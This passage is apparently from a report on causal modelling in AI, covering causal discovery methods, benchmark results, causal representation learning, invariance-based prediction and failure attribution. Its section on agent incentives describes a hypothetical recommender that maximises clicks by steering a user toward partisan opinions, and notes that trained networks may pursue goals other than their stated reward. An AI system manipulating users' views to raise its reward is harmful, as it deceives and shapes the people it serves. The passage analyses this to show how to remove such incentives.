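Here n is the number of patients, k is the number of probabilities that the graph requires, and those probabilities take the values that fit the data best. A greedy search starts from a graph with no arrows and repeatedly adds the connection that raises the score most. For the hospital's 1,000 patients, it would do the following:

1. It connects severity and treatment, which raises the score by 189 points.
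2. It connects severity and recovery, which adds 69 points.
3. It connects treatment and recovery. This improves the fit by 9.7 points and costs 6.9 in complexity, so the connection only just earns its place.
4. It tries removing each connection, finds that the score always falls, and stops.

The search finds all three connections, but the severity-first and treatment-first graphs get exactly the same score.

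### What discovery methods assume

In their basic forms, both methods assume that the data include every common cause of the recorded variables. This assumption would fail if the doctors had also considered frailty. Both methods also rely on faithfulness, the assumption that variables which look independent really are unconnected. Suppose a drug raises blood pressure directly and lowers it by the same amount through weight loss. The two effects cancel out, and the PC algorithm would wrongly remove the connection between the drug and blood pressure. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) note in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that nobody can test faithfulness.

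Researchers can choose between equivalent graphs by making stronger assumptions about the mechanisms. For example, they may assume that each effect is a curved function of its causes plus independent noise. If X causes Y, what remains of Y after predicting it from X is then unrelated to X. Predicting X from Y usually leaves a remainder that is related to Y, so researchers can tell which variable is the cause. Straight-line relationships also work if the noise doesn't follow a bell curve, or if it does and its size is known or equal for every variable. These assumptions are of little help with the hospital's table, because its variables are all yes-or-no and adding noise to a yes or a no makes little sense.

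### How simulations flattered some methods

Researchers have mostly tested discovery methods on simulated data, where they know the true graph because they wrote it. Two methods, NOTEARS and GOLEM, adjust the strengths of all possible arrows at once, much as training adjusts the weights of a neural network. They recovered the simulated graphs very well, but Reisach and colleagues found that they were probably relying on an unintended pattern in the simulated data.

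In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise, so variation builds up along the arrows. Suppose A causes B and B causes C, each effect is 1.5 times its cause plus noise, and A and both noise terms have a variance of 1. The variance of B is then 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25, and that of C is 1.5² × 3.25 + 1, or about 8.3. Sorting the variables from lowest to highest variance therefore puts them in causal order.

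To show how much this accident helped, Reisach and colleagues wrote a simple program that sorts variables by variance and then uses ordinary regression to decide which earlier variables affect each later one. It did as well as NOTEARS and GOLEM. In the simulations, the order of the variances agreed with the direction of cause and effect more than 94% of the time. In a real dataset on signalling between proteins, it agreed 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

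Variance also depends on the units. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million, which could be enough to reverse an arrow. When the researchers rescaled every simulated variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and GOLEM no longer recovered the true graphs. The researchers also warn that rescaling does not make a simulation fair, because correlations between neighbouring variables also tend to get stronger along the causal order.

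### Tests on real data

Rivers provide real data with known arrows, because water flows downstream. *CausalRivers* (Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues, 2025) compiles five years of measurements, taken every 15 minutes, from 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. Rain that falls on several rivers at once acts as a hidden common cause. The paper compares established discovery methods with simple rules, such as assuming that the smaller river flows into the larger one. The simple rules could work reasonably well in settings where many of the discovery methods performed poorly.

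An easier task is to identify which of two variables is the cause when one is known to cause the other. *FoundCause* (2026) reports that two methods designed for this task each got the direction right for 60.3% of the pairs in a standard collection of real data, where guessing would get 50%. Both got nearly 70% under the collection's own weighting, which counts some pairs more than others.

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 18 methods on 1,200 simulated systems and a small set of real tables. Its main measure, F1, combines the share of reported arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect score is 1. Three of the strongest methods were neural networks already trained on large collections of mostly simulated datasets with known graphs.

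| Method | Random simulated systems | Simulated everyday processes | Simulated scientific formulas | Real tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| TabCausal | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| CDFM | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.39 |

FoundCause led on all three kinds of simulation but lost about two-thirds of its score on real tables, possibly because the simulations resembled its training data. The PC algorithm scored 0.31 on the random systems, barely more than the 0.28 of a control that put the variables in random order. Most of the improvement from larger tables came by 1,000 rows, and scores hardly rose beyond 2,000. The published graphs for the real tables come from experts or experiments, and nobody has independently verified them, so some of the arrows counted as errors may have been right.

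In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) investigated why such methods fail. They tracked 71 types of corporate action, such as a change of personnel, and 11 accounting items, such as revenue, at 2,901 American companies over 31 quarters. Three annotators judged which actions directly affect which items. The test was whether a method would rank an item that an action affects above one that it does not.

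The best discovery method ranked 70% of such pairs correctly. Cross-correlation, which only checks whether an action and later values of an item tend to vary together, scored 82%. Part of that score came from the fact that some items are affected by many actions and others by almost none. A rule that used only this fact and ignored the company data scored 86%. When the researchers removed this advantage, cross-correlation scored 64% and the best discovery method 58%, a difference within the margins of error. The researchers had also helped the discovery methods by checking each one's settings against the right answers when choosing them. But the two constraint-based methods were too slow to run without restrictions, so they might do better with more computing power.

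Jonnalagedda and colleagues then made the task easier. A discovery method has to choose which other variables to hold fixed when it tests a connection, and they took these from the experts' graph. Indirect associations should then have disappeared and direct ones remained, but the test became worse at telling them apart, and its score fell from 65% to 53%. Between 64% and 83% of the associations that should have disappeared remained. The researchers suspect unrecorded common causes, arrows missing from the experts' graph, or limits of the statistical tests. The annotators had agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct effects, so the graph itself was open to dispute.

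### What interventions add

An experiment can settle questions that records leave open. Suppose the hospital decides by coin toss who gets the treatment and checks everyone's severity afterwards. If severity comes first, the coin toss won't depend on it, so half the treated patients will be severely ill and 70% will recover. If the treatment affects severity, 80% of them will be severely ill and 58% will recover. A few hundred patients would be enough to tell which graph is right.

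Discovery methods do not always make good use of data from interventions. Li and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 ordinary rows, then on 800 ordinary rows plus 200 from interventions. On the systems built from scientific formulas, TabCausal's score rose from 0.47 to 0.53, and that of AVICI, another pretrained network, rose from 0.33 to 0.41. The score of an older method, IGSP, fell from 0.21 to 0.16. In a separate test on random systems, IGSP dropped from 0.40 to 0.13 when the interventions changed several variables at once, probably because it needs many examples of each intervention. TabCausal also had the best score on the seven real tables that included interventions, but that score was only 0.46, so many arrows were still missing or wrong.

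Interventions outside a laboratory are often rare and overlap in time. In the company data, a typical action shared its quarter with another action 89% of the time, and nobody can separate the effects of two actions that always happen together. The researchers calculated that a simple comparison would need about 750 instances of an action to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a tenth of a standard deviation). Of the 71 actions, 40 occurred less often than that.

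Some researchers have built systems on which they can intervene as much as they like. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled laboratories that manipulate and measure a range of physical variables. The researchers know how each laboratory works, and they checked its causal graph by experiment. A hospital can't intervene so freely. It can assign treatments at random if an ethics committee agrees, but it can't give patients a severe disease to study the effects.

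### Graphs and experiments from language models

Many arrows are common knowledge. A discovery algorithm uses only columns of numbers, whereas a language model can use the columns' names. Its training text may mention, for example, that doctors assess severity before choosing a treatment. De Felice and colleagues used this kind of knowledge for their classifier's graph. However, the model may return the usual graph even where the local facts are different. Li and colleagues point out that its answers can depend on what the names suggest as well as on the statistical evidence.

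AI agents helped write 200 of the simulated systems in *CausalArena*, including one about wildfire smoke with 20 variables and 26 arrows. The agents worked in stages, and people and language models reviewed the work. A language model also rated the quality of 20 systems. The average rating was 3.80 for versions based on an initial idea alone, 4.37 with background material and a plan of the variables and causal chains, and 4.48 after a review of the graph for duplicate variables and unsupported shortcuts. These ratings show that planning makes a graph more plausible to a language model, but not that its arrows match causal relationships in the real world.

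Murphy's program uses a language model more cautiously. It tests every suggested equation against the data, so a bad suggestion wastes little more than computing time. It then chooses the next experiment by finding the one for which the leading equations' predictions differ most. On the second of the three chemical reactions, its error was 0.033, below the limit of 0.05 for a pass. A rival system that also used a language model had an error of 0.75. Its equation contained a constant of about 10<sup>−69</sup> and raised the temperature to the power of 25.8. That equation is readable, but it corresponds to no plausible chemical mechanism.

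Murphy scores the equations on their predictions for new experiments, because different mechanisms can predict the same results. This is sensible for forecasting a reaction, but someone who wants to know why a system made a decision can't tell from the score whether the equation describes what really happens.

### When nobody has named the variables

Whether an arrow exists can depend on how people define the variables. In the company data, the annotators could not decide on 130 of the 781 combinations of action and item. For example, a plan to leave a line of business affects one of the items only if it involves a foreign subsidiary or a cut to a pension scheme, and the data do not record which plans do. Someone would have to split the variable in two before any discovery method could determine whether the arrow exists.

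The companies' variables had names, but a camera records only pixels. A causal graph of pixels would be useless, since one pixel does not cause another. Causal representation learning tries to recover the variables behind the images, such as the position and brightness of a lamp. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved that even if such variables are independent of one another, no method is guaranteed to recover them from observations alone without assumptions about the data and the learning method.

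The reason is similar to the one for equivalent graphs. Let z<sub>1</sub> be the lamp's position and z<sub>2</sub> its brightness, and suppose that they are independent and that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Now define two mixtures:

u<sub>1</sub> = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>) / √2

u<sub>2</sub> = (z<sub>1</sub> − z<sub>2</sub>) / √2

The mixtures are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A network could describe each photograph by its mixtures, convert them back to position and brightness, and draw the same pictures with the same frequency. The photographs therefore give no reason to prefer one description over the other. The same problem arises if the variables follow some other smooth distribution, because a network can first stretch them into bell curves.

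The choice matters as soon as someone changes a variable. Changing u<sub>1</sub> alone both moves the lamp and changes its brightness. People would have no name for such a variable and could not check an arrow pointing to it.

### Information that identifies the variables

Extra information can help distinguish between causal models that fit the data equally well. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) lists several kinds used in earlier research, including interventions, changing conditions and time.

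| Extra information | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | Someone dims the lamp without moving it | One true variable changes, but both mixtures do |
| Several environments | Brightness varies more in one room than in another | One true variable has a new distribution, but both mixtures do |
| Time | Position changes slowly, while brightness flickers | Each true variable predicts only its own future, but each mixture also helps to predict the other's |

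Suppose the lamp's position has a correlation of 0.9 from one video frame to the next, and its brightness a correlation of 0.5. Neither helps to predict the other. But u<sub>1</sub> in one frame has a correlation of (0.9 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.2 with u<sub>2</sub> in the next, which shows that u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> are mixtures. If position and brightness had the same correlation from frame to frame, this value would be zero, and the order of the frames would not help to separate them.

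Each remedy adds an assumption, for example that whoever dimmed the lamp did not also move it. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) describes a test of such methods on one of the causal chambers, where researchers know and control the true variables. A method that fails on such a simple device will probably fail elsewhere, but success there would not guarantee success in a hospital.

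### What LeJEPA recovers

LeJEPA, the method that Klindt and colleagues study, belongs to a family of designs that LeCun proposed as a basis for world models. It trains an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, to give similar numbers to both images in a related pair, such as two frames of a video. The encoder could do this by giving every image the same numbers, which would be useless, so training also requires the numbers to follow a bell curve across all the images.

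The main theorem applies to a world with N hidden variables that are independent, follow a bell curve and change between the two images according to this rule:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · η

Here z holds the variables behind the first image, z′ holds those behind the second, and η is fresh bell-curve noise. ρ, which is between 0 and 1, is the correlation between a variable's values in the two images, and it is the same for every variable. Each variable must also be independent of changes in the others. The encoder must output exactly N numbers and reach the best possible training result on unlimited data. Under these conditions, its output is a rotation of the true variables, possibly with a reflection. The image can depend on the variables in a very complicated way, as long as an encoder can undo it.

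The proof shows that any distortion lowers the correlation between the outputs for the two paired images. The part of an output that is linear in the true variables has a correlation of ρ between the two images, a quadratic part only ρ², a cubic part ρ³, and so on. With ρ = 0.9, an undistorted output has a correlation of 0.9. An output that is 80% linear and 20% quadratic has a correlation of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.882, so training favours the undistorted output.

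Klindt and colleagues prove three further results. Within a wider class of worlds with independent variables, the bell curve is the only distribution for which the method recovers the variables in this straight-line form. If training comes close to the best result, the error stays small. A planner that uses the rotated variables chooses the same actions as one that uses the true variables, provided the quantity it minimizes does not depend on the rotation, as with the distance to a goal.

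For a readable causal model, two of the theorem's conditions are more limiting than the bell curve. The first is that every variable changes at the same rate, so the way they change over time cannot separate them. The encoder may then output a rotation of position and brightness, which is a pair of mixtures like u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub>, and a person still couldn't name its outputs. The second is that the variables must be independent of one another, which leaves no arrows between them to discover. Severity, treatment and recovery would not meet this condition. Klindt and colleagues regard actions that work as interventions, and causal graphs between the variables, as future work.

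### The robotic-arm test

When the researchers created data that met the conditions, the method worked as the theorem predicted. They measured success with R², the share of variation that a straight-line formula explains, where 1 is perfect. With up to 2,048 hidden variables, R² stayed above 0.999.

They then used pictures of a simulated robotic arm with two joints, whose angles were the hidden variables. In one version, they drew the angles from a bell curve and made each pair by changing them slightly at random. When the correlation within pairs was 0.99, the encoder reached an R² of 0.95. In the other version, the pairs came from 10,000 recordings of the arm carrying out a task under a trained controller. Here the true angles explained at most half of the variation in the encoder's output. With pairs of neighbouring frames, a linear formula recovered one joint's angle from the output fairly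 well, with an R² of 0.71, but could not recover the other's.

The two versions used the same cameras, arm and training method, and differed only in how the arm moved. A controller with a goal keeps the arm in a few useful positions, so the angles do not follow a bell curve. The two joints also changed at different rates, and the angles jumped when a joint reached the end of its range. Because several conditions were broken at once, the test cannot show which one made the second encoder worse. Plans based on the second encoder moved the arm along longer paths than necessary, while plans based on the first were about as good as plans that used the true angles.

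Klindt and colleagues advise developers to collect data from nearly random exploration. This is possible with a simulated arm, but robots at work and people writing sentences act with a purpose, so the data they produce is not close to random.

### How far this is from language

The researchers could not measure how well the encoder recovered the true variables behind ordinary photographs, because nobody knows what those variables are. Instead, they checked whether a simple formula could read labelled properties of the images from the encoder's output. After training on the same photographs, LeJEPA scored 0.68 and DINO, an established method, scored 0.59. This shows that LeJEPA's output is useful, but it could be useful without matching the variables that produced the pictures.

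Text is further from the theorem's conditions, which require a fixed number of independent quantities that each follow a bell curve. The subjects of a conversation, such as a contract, a diagnosis or a promise, depend on one another, many are either present or absent, and new ones appear partway through. Klindt and colleagues list variables that depend on one another among the open questions, and report no experiments with language.

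For now, developers who want named causal variables from text have to choose the names themselves. Jonnalagedda and colleagues did this for the company data, then had a language model read official filings and assign each event to one of the action types. In a check of 30 events, the model had invented none and misclassified two. The researchers discarded any event that did not fit the prepared list. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list and cannot discard questions that don't fit one.

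## What a causal design makes predictable

If the causal model in an AI system is correct, with the right variables and arrows, people can use it to predict four things: the effect of changing an input, which changes in conditions will break the system, what an agent has an incentive to influence, and which component caused a failure. Each prediction requires different knowledge. Most experiments so far concern changes in conditions.

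### The effect of changing an input

An engineer can test how a system responds to a different input without a causal model, even if the system is an opaque network. For example, they can edit one field in a patient's record, run the system again and compare the outputs. The other fields stay the same in this test, but when one variable changes in the real world, others usually change with it.

Suppose a system computes a risk score as 0.5 points for each kilogram of excess weight plus 0.2 points for each unit of blood pressure above 120. A patient with 20 excess kilograms and a blood pressure of 150 scores 10 + 6 = 16. If an engineer lowers only the weight in her record by 10 kilograms, the score falls to 5 + 6 = 11. If she actually loses 10 kilograms, and each kilogram lost lowers her blood pressure by one unit, the score falls to 5 + 4 = 9.

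To predict the 9, people have to know that weight affects blood pressure, and by how much. As in the hospital example, the graph and suitable data are enough to predict an average, but predicting the result for one patient also requires the functions.

### Which changes will break the system

In a hypothetical example, an infection spreads in two towns. In both, 40% of people exposed to it fall ill, compared with 10% of the others. In the first town, 80% of ill people have a fever when they see a doctor. In the second, only 40% do, because many take painkillers beforehand. In both towns, 10% of people who are not ill have a fever.

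A system trained on exposure and fever data from the first town would estimate a 13% risk of illness for an exposed patient without a fever. In the second town, the correct figure is 31%. Someone who had the graph and knew about the painkillers could have predicted that the estimate would be too low there, without any patient data from the second town.

| Change | Predictor using exposure only | Predictor using exposure and fever |
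|---|---|---|
| More people are exposed | Still valid | Still valid |
| People take painkillers | Still valid | Breaks |
| A new strain infects more of those exposed | Breaks | Breaks |

*Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, a 2019 paper, gives the general rule that a predictor using all the direct causes of an outcome stays valid when someone intervenes on any of its features. A predictor that also uses symptoms is only sure to stay valid if nobody intervenes on them. To apply the rule, people need to know both the causal graph and which mechanisms will change, because the graph doesn't show facts such as patients in the next town taking painkillers.

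### What an agent has an incentive to influence

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with two extra kinds of node, one for an agent's decisions and one for its rewards. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues used these diagrams to develop a theory of incentives in *Agent Incentives* (2021). One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks.

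The posts affect clicks in two ways. Users click on posts that suit their present opinions, but posts can also change those opinions and so affect later clicks:

posts → later opinions → clicks

Suppose the system shows a user 100 posts a week for two weeks (the numbers here are invented). She clicks on 40% of moderate posts and 20% of partisan ones. But after a week of partisan posts, her opinions have shifted, and she clicks on 70% of partisan posts.

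| Plan | Clicks in week 1 | Clicks in week 2 | Total | Total predicted from her original opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate posts | 40 | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| Partisan posts | 20 | 70 | 90 | 40 |

A system that maximises actual clicks would choose partisan posts, giving up 20 clicks in the first week to gain 30 in the second, even if no developer intended this. Developers can tell from the path from decision through opinions to reward that changing opinions could increase the reward. Whether it does depends on the click rates. If the user clicked on only 55% of partisan posts in the second week, that plan would yield 75 clicks and the system would choose moderate posts.

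Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks it would get if the user kept her original opinions. This removes the arrow from later opinions to reward, and the last column of the table shows that moderate posts then earn the highest reward. The posts can still change her opinions, but the system gains nothing from the change. They prove that, for a single decision, an agent has no such incentive to control a variable if no path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward.

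The guarantee holds only if people know what the system is really optimising and every path by which its actions could affect that quantity. If developers updated the record of the user's "original" opinions each week from her latest clicks, they would reopen the path. A trained network may also pursue something other than the reward its developers wrote down. An agent robust enough to meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem would have learned the causes of its reward, but nobody could read the causal diagram from its weights.

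### Which component caused a failure

After a failure, engineers can use a causal model of the system itself to replay the case with one component corrected. Suppose the hospital's treatment system also weighs the harm from side effects against the benefit of treatment, which is still 20 points for severe patients and 10 for mild ones. The system treats a mildly ill patient, who suffers badly from the side effects.

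The logs show that the scan reader put the probability of severe disease at 60%, when a good reader would have given 10%. They also show that someone had entered the penalty for side effects as 5 instead of 12.

| Component corrected | Benefit | Cost | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 16 | 5 | Treat |
| Scan reader | 11 | 5 | Treat |
| Side-effect cost | 16 | 12 | Treat |
| Both | 11 | 12 | Do not treat |

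Correcting either fault alone would have changed nothing, so neither component is responsible under a simple "but for" test. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the effect of correcting each fault over the possible orders of correction, would divide the responsibility equally. Engineers can calculate either answer, but they have to choose a definition of responsibility first.

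To trace a failure, engineers also need a log of the intermediate values, a copy of each component that can run separately, and a standard for what each component should have done. An explicit design supplies the components, but often not the standard. The readmission simulation by Binkyte and colleagues did not test whether engineers can trace failures in this way.

### The early tests of invariance

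The infection example also shows how researchers have tried to find causes by looking for stability. In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed invariant causal prediction, which checks whether each possible set of features has the same relation to the outcome in all environments. Suppose half the people in the first town have been exposed, but only 20% of those in the second.

| Features | People with these features | Ill, first town | Ill, second town |
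|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everyone | 25% | 16% |
| Exposure | Exposed | 40% | 40% |
| Fever | Feverish | 73% | 43% |
| Exposure and fever | Exposed and feverish | 84% | 73% |

Only exposure passes. When several sets pass, the method keeps only the features they have in common, which makes it cautious. If the towns were identical, even the empty set would pass, so the method would name no causes. It may also name none if an unrecorded cause differs between the towns, because there may then be no set that passes.

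Checking every set is impossible when there are thousands of features, and it does not work on raw images. Invariant Risk Minimization, or IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead trains a network Φ to minimise:

Σ<sub>e</sub> [ R<sub>e</sub>(Φ) + λ · (slope of R<sub>e</sub>(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ]

R<sub>e</sub> is the error in environment e, and w scales the network's predictions. If a different w would reduce the error in some environment, the slope of the error there is not zero, and training adds a penalty scaled by λ. A feature that predicts strongly in one town and weakly in the other needs a different w in each, so training discourages its use.

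In the best-known demonstration, a digit's shape predicted its label correctly 75% of the time. Its colour predicted the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but 10% in the test. A network that relied on colour alone would average 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test. The network trained with IRM relied mainly on shape.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed in 2021 that IRM can easily fail. Even in a simple linear setting, it may need more training environments than there are unreliable features. With ten such features and data from ten hospitals, a predictor can meet IRM's condition perfectly in training and still depend on the unreliable features. Binkyte and colleagues cite this result to support their call for benchmarks with many different environments.

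By then Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had built DomainBed, a common test for such methods on image datasets. They found that no method consistently beat ordinary training, which pools the data from all environments and minimises the average error.

### Sixteen tasks with real data

These results might mean only that IRM and similar methods are bad at finding causes. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) therefore chose the causal features by hand, consulting published research and a doctor. They used 16 prediction tasks based on real tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In each task, they trained models on some groups of people or places and tested them on others.

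| Group | Criterion | Examples for predicting diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Almost certainly affects the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue | Education, former smoking |
| Arguably causal | All causal features, plus those that may affect the outcome or where influence may run both ways | Obesity, diet |
| Anti-causal | The outcome almost certainly affects it | High blood pressure, heart disease |

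The main comparison included 42,000 trained models. In all 16 tasks, models using every available feature were the most accurate, up to the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer.

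The causal features also did not provide a smaller drop in accuracy under new conditions, a benefit for which proponents might accept lower accuracy overall. In seven tasks, the drop was significantly smaller with all features than with causal features alone. The causal features had a smaller drop in only one task, predicting hospital deaths, where the model simply gave the most common answer. Adding anti-causal features improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks that had such features.

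Invariant risk minimization and four related methods did no better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could run them. Causal discovery also helped little, as invariant causal prediction returned causes in only one of six tasks and the PC algorithm in only four of 14. In one of those four, PC returned the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment.

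The hand-sorting is an obvious weakness. In the hospital-death task, the researchers counted only five of 7,491 features as causal, so the causal models may have lost accuracy because the list was too short. But models using the wider list of 1,445 features did not perform best either. The researchers trained 468,000 more models to check the results, partly by removing single features and trying 500 random feature sets for each task. The one clear exception was predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tested improved accuracy on new groups, although that skill is surely a cause.

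Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason why using all the features works. If two states differ only in how many people of each kind live there, the best prediction for each kind of person is the same in both, whether or not the features are causes. A standard model with enough data will come close to that prediction. They do not dispute the causal theory, but they doubt that its assumptions hold in data like these.

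### Replies and later tests

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) mainly replies that the supposedly causal features were not stable. It examines three tasks where causal features had done especially badly. Many of those features, such as place of birth in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the outcome, while many non-causal features had almost none. Either the causal labels were wrong or there were unrecorded confounders.

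This is a good defence of the theory, but it is less helpful to developers. Machlanski and colleagues could see which features were unstable because they had data from the new groups, which a developer does not have when choosing features before a system's release.

They also simulated an outcome that depends on one stable feature and several unstable ones. A simplified version has one unstable feature, and every effect and variance is 1 in training. If s is the strength of the unstable relation after training, the average squared errors are:

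| s | Stable feature only: 1 + s² | Both features: 1 + (1 − s)² |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | 2 | 5 |

Leaving out the unstable relation helps only after it has lost half its strength. This fits Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, in which causal features did better only after a large shift. But the simulation defines a feature as causal because its relation stays fixed, so it cannot show how often the relations of real causes stay fixed.

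In *When Shift Happens*, Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) blame hidden confounders whose distribution differs between places. They compared five training methods under new conditions on eight real datasets, using the same three nested sets of features.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
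| Training for the worst environment | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| REx, a relative of IRM | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The narrow causal set always performed worst, but for three methods the arguably causal set did slightly better than all features together. The researchers averaged results over randomly chosen settings instead of tuning each method, so differences of a point or less mean little. IRM scored 12 points below the trees, which is harder to dismiss.

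Their explanation suggests a reason to include features that don't cause the outcome. If nobody recorded frailty, a patient's use of a walking stick would help predict her recovery because it is a sign of frailty. But the evidence for hidden confounders is indirect. In all eight datasets the relation between features and outcome differed from place to place, but a change in the causal mechanism itself would produce the same differences. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also reports that boosted trees handle such shifts better than methods designed to handle them.

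Another reply is that the benchmarks are too easy. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a network that learns to call any animal on grass a cow because its training photographs showed cows in pasture and camels in the desert. A test exposes this only if it includes camels on grass. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful change of this kind, which is why ordinary training does so well on them.

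Models that are more accurate in training are usually more accurate on a new dataset as a whole, but *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identifies coherent subsets where this pattern breaks down. Averages can hide these failures. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the pattern. None of this shows how often systems in use meet conditions that favour causal features. If researchers choose tests because correlations reverse in them, causal methods should do better almost by construction.

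Nastl and Hardt themselves mention predicting who will die of pneumonia outside hospital as a promising case for causal methods. Hospital records made asthma look protective because doctors gave asthmatic patients more intensive care. A system trained on those records would be dangerous if a hospital used it to decide whom to send home, and a causal graph that included the care would show why.

The evidence from intensive care is more mixed. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, a 2025 paper, describes a model trained on patients aged 75 or under and tested on older ones. The version with only causal variables remained accurate, but one that also used the other variables did better.

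### When knowing the graph helps

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026) tested how much a correct causal graph helps prediction, and how much of that benefit remains when the graph has to be estimated. They simulated 3,450 prediction tasks with up to 1,000 features and no change of conditions. They gave each model only the outcome's direct causes, its direct effects and the other causes of those effects. In theory, no other feature adds information about the outcome once these are known.

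Using only the features in the true set reduced the typical error by 35% for a simple regression and 24% for a neural network, but by only 4% for boosted trees, which ignore many irrelevant features on their own. The benefit mostly disappeared when the researchers had to discover the set from data. One discovery algorithm finished only 9.4% of tasks with 80 features and none with 100. Others ran on up to 200 features, but the true set helps most when there are more than 200. Leaving out a feature that belongs in the set reduced accuracy more than adding one that does not.

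In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust, Bareinboim and colleagues (2026) consider developers who have a few labelled cases from the new conditions. In their skin-cancer example, one symptom looks different in a population with different skin tones, and nobody knows whether a second one does. The safer predictor would use only the causes of the cancer. Another would also use the second symptom, which is useful if it has not changed.

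In a linear setting, n new cases can identify the best of k candidate predictors only if the gap between the predictors' errors is at least on the order of log(k) / n. If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can reliably gain from the causal knowledge. Large changes in conditions usually create large gaps, so that is when causal knowledge helps most.

Developers also have to choose the right kind of stability. Behnam and Wang explain in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) that different causal graphs require incompatible conditions. If a disease causes the symptoms in the data, a network's internal summary of them should look the same in every hospital for patients with the same diagnosis. If the data instead contain causes of the disease, patients with the same summary should have the same risk in every hospital. Imposing the wrong condition can remove information the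 prediction needs. Behnam and Wang's method chooses between three such conditions during training. They report the best accuracy so far on three of DomainBed's image collections, but the method assumes that one of three basic graphs is correct and that the training environments differ enough to identify which one.

### Accuracy is not predictability

These studies mostly measure how often a predictor is right, but opacity also concerns whether people can tell when it will be wrong. The table of squared errors above shows that a developer who knows that s lies between −1 and 1 can promise that the stable predictor's error will not exceed 2. A predictor that uses both features could have an error anywhere from 1 to 5. The stable predictor is less accurate if nothing changes, but its worst case is much better. The promise also depends on the stable feature's effect staying the same.

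A system that always gives the same answer is predictable but useless, so stability alone is not enough. A more useful system would fail in ways people could foresee, as with the painkillers. Nastl and Hardt's results count against the claim that causal features reduce the drop in accuracy. They don't show whether an engineer with a correct graph could have predicted which groups the drop would affect. None of the studies above tested this. Researchers could do so by asking engineers to predict failures before release, giving the graph to some of them and not to others.

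The closest evidence comes from language models that nobody designed to be causal. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) describes attempts to predict whether a model's answer will be correct. Some methods used causal features, meaning internal features that change the answer when they are changed. Under new conditions, these methods did significantly better than methods based on other internal features, and the model's own confidence became much less informative. One of the causal methods did best on eight of ten tasks. This supports looking for causes inside a trained network, which developers can do without building a causal model into it.

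### What a correct model cannot predict

Even with a correct model of today's mechanisms, developers may be unable to predict that one of them will change. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. A causal graph for either state would have the same arrow from class size to teaching outcomes. Developers could add a variable to account for the difference only if they knew what caused it.

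A model can also fail when a variable it omits starts to vary for the first time. If everyone in a town drinks the same water, a model of illness there can make correct predictions without including water, which is part of the noise term. When half the town switches to a contaminated well, the noise changes, and nobody could have learned from the model to watch the water supply.

People also respond to the system. Even if the recommender gains nothing from changing its users' opinions, publishers want clicks and will learn to write whatever it promotes. Data from before its release don't show this response. Researchers can extend causal influence diagrams to several agents, each with its own decisions and rewards, but they then need to know what every agent wants and what it expects the others to do. Even then, the diagram may not give a single prediction. If two publishers choose between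 covering sport and politics, and each does best by covering the one the other ignores, there are two stable outcomes, and the diagram gives no reason to expect one over the other.

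## How far uncertainty can be quantified

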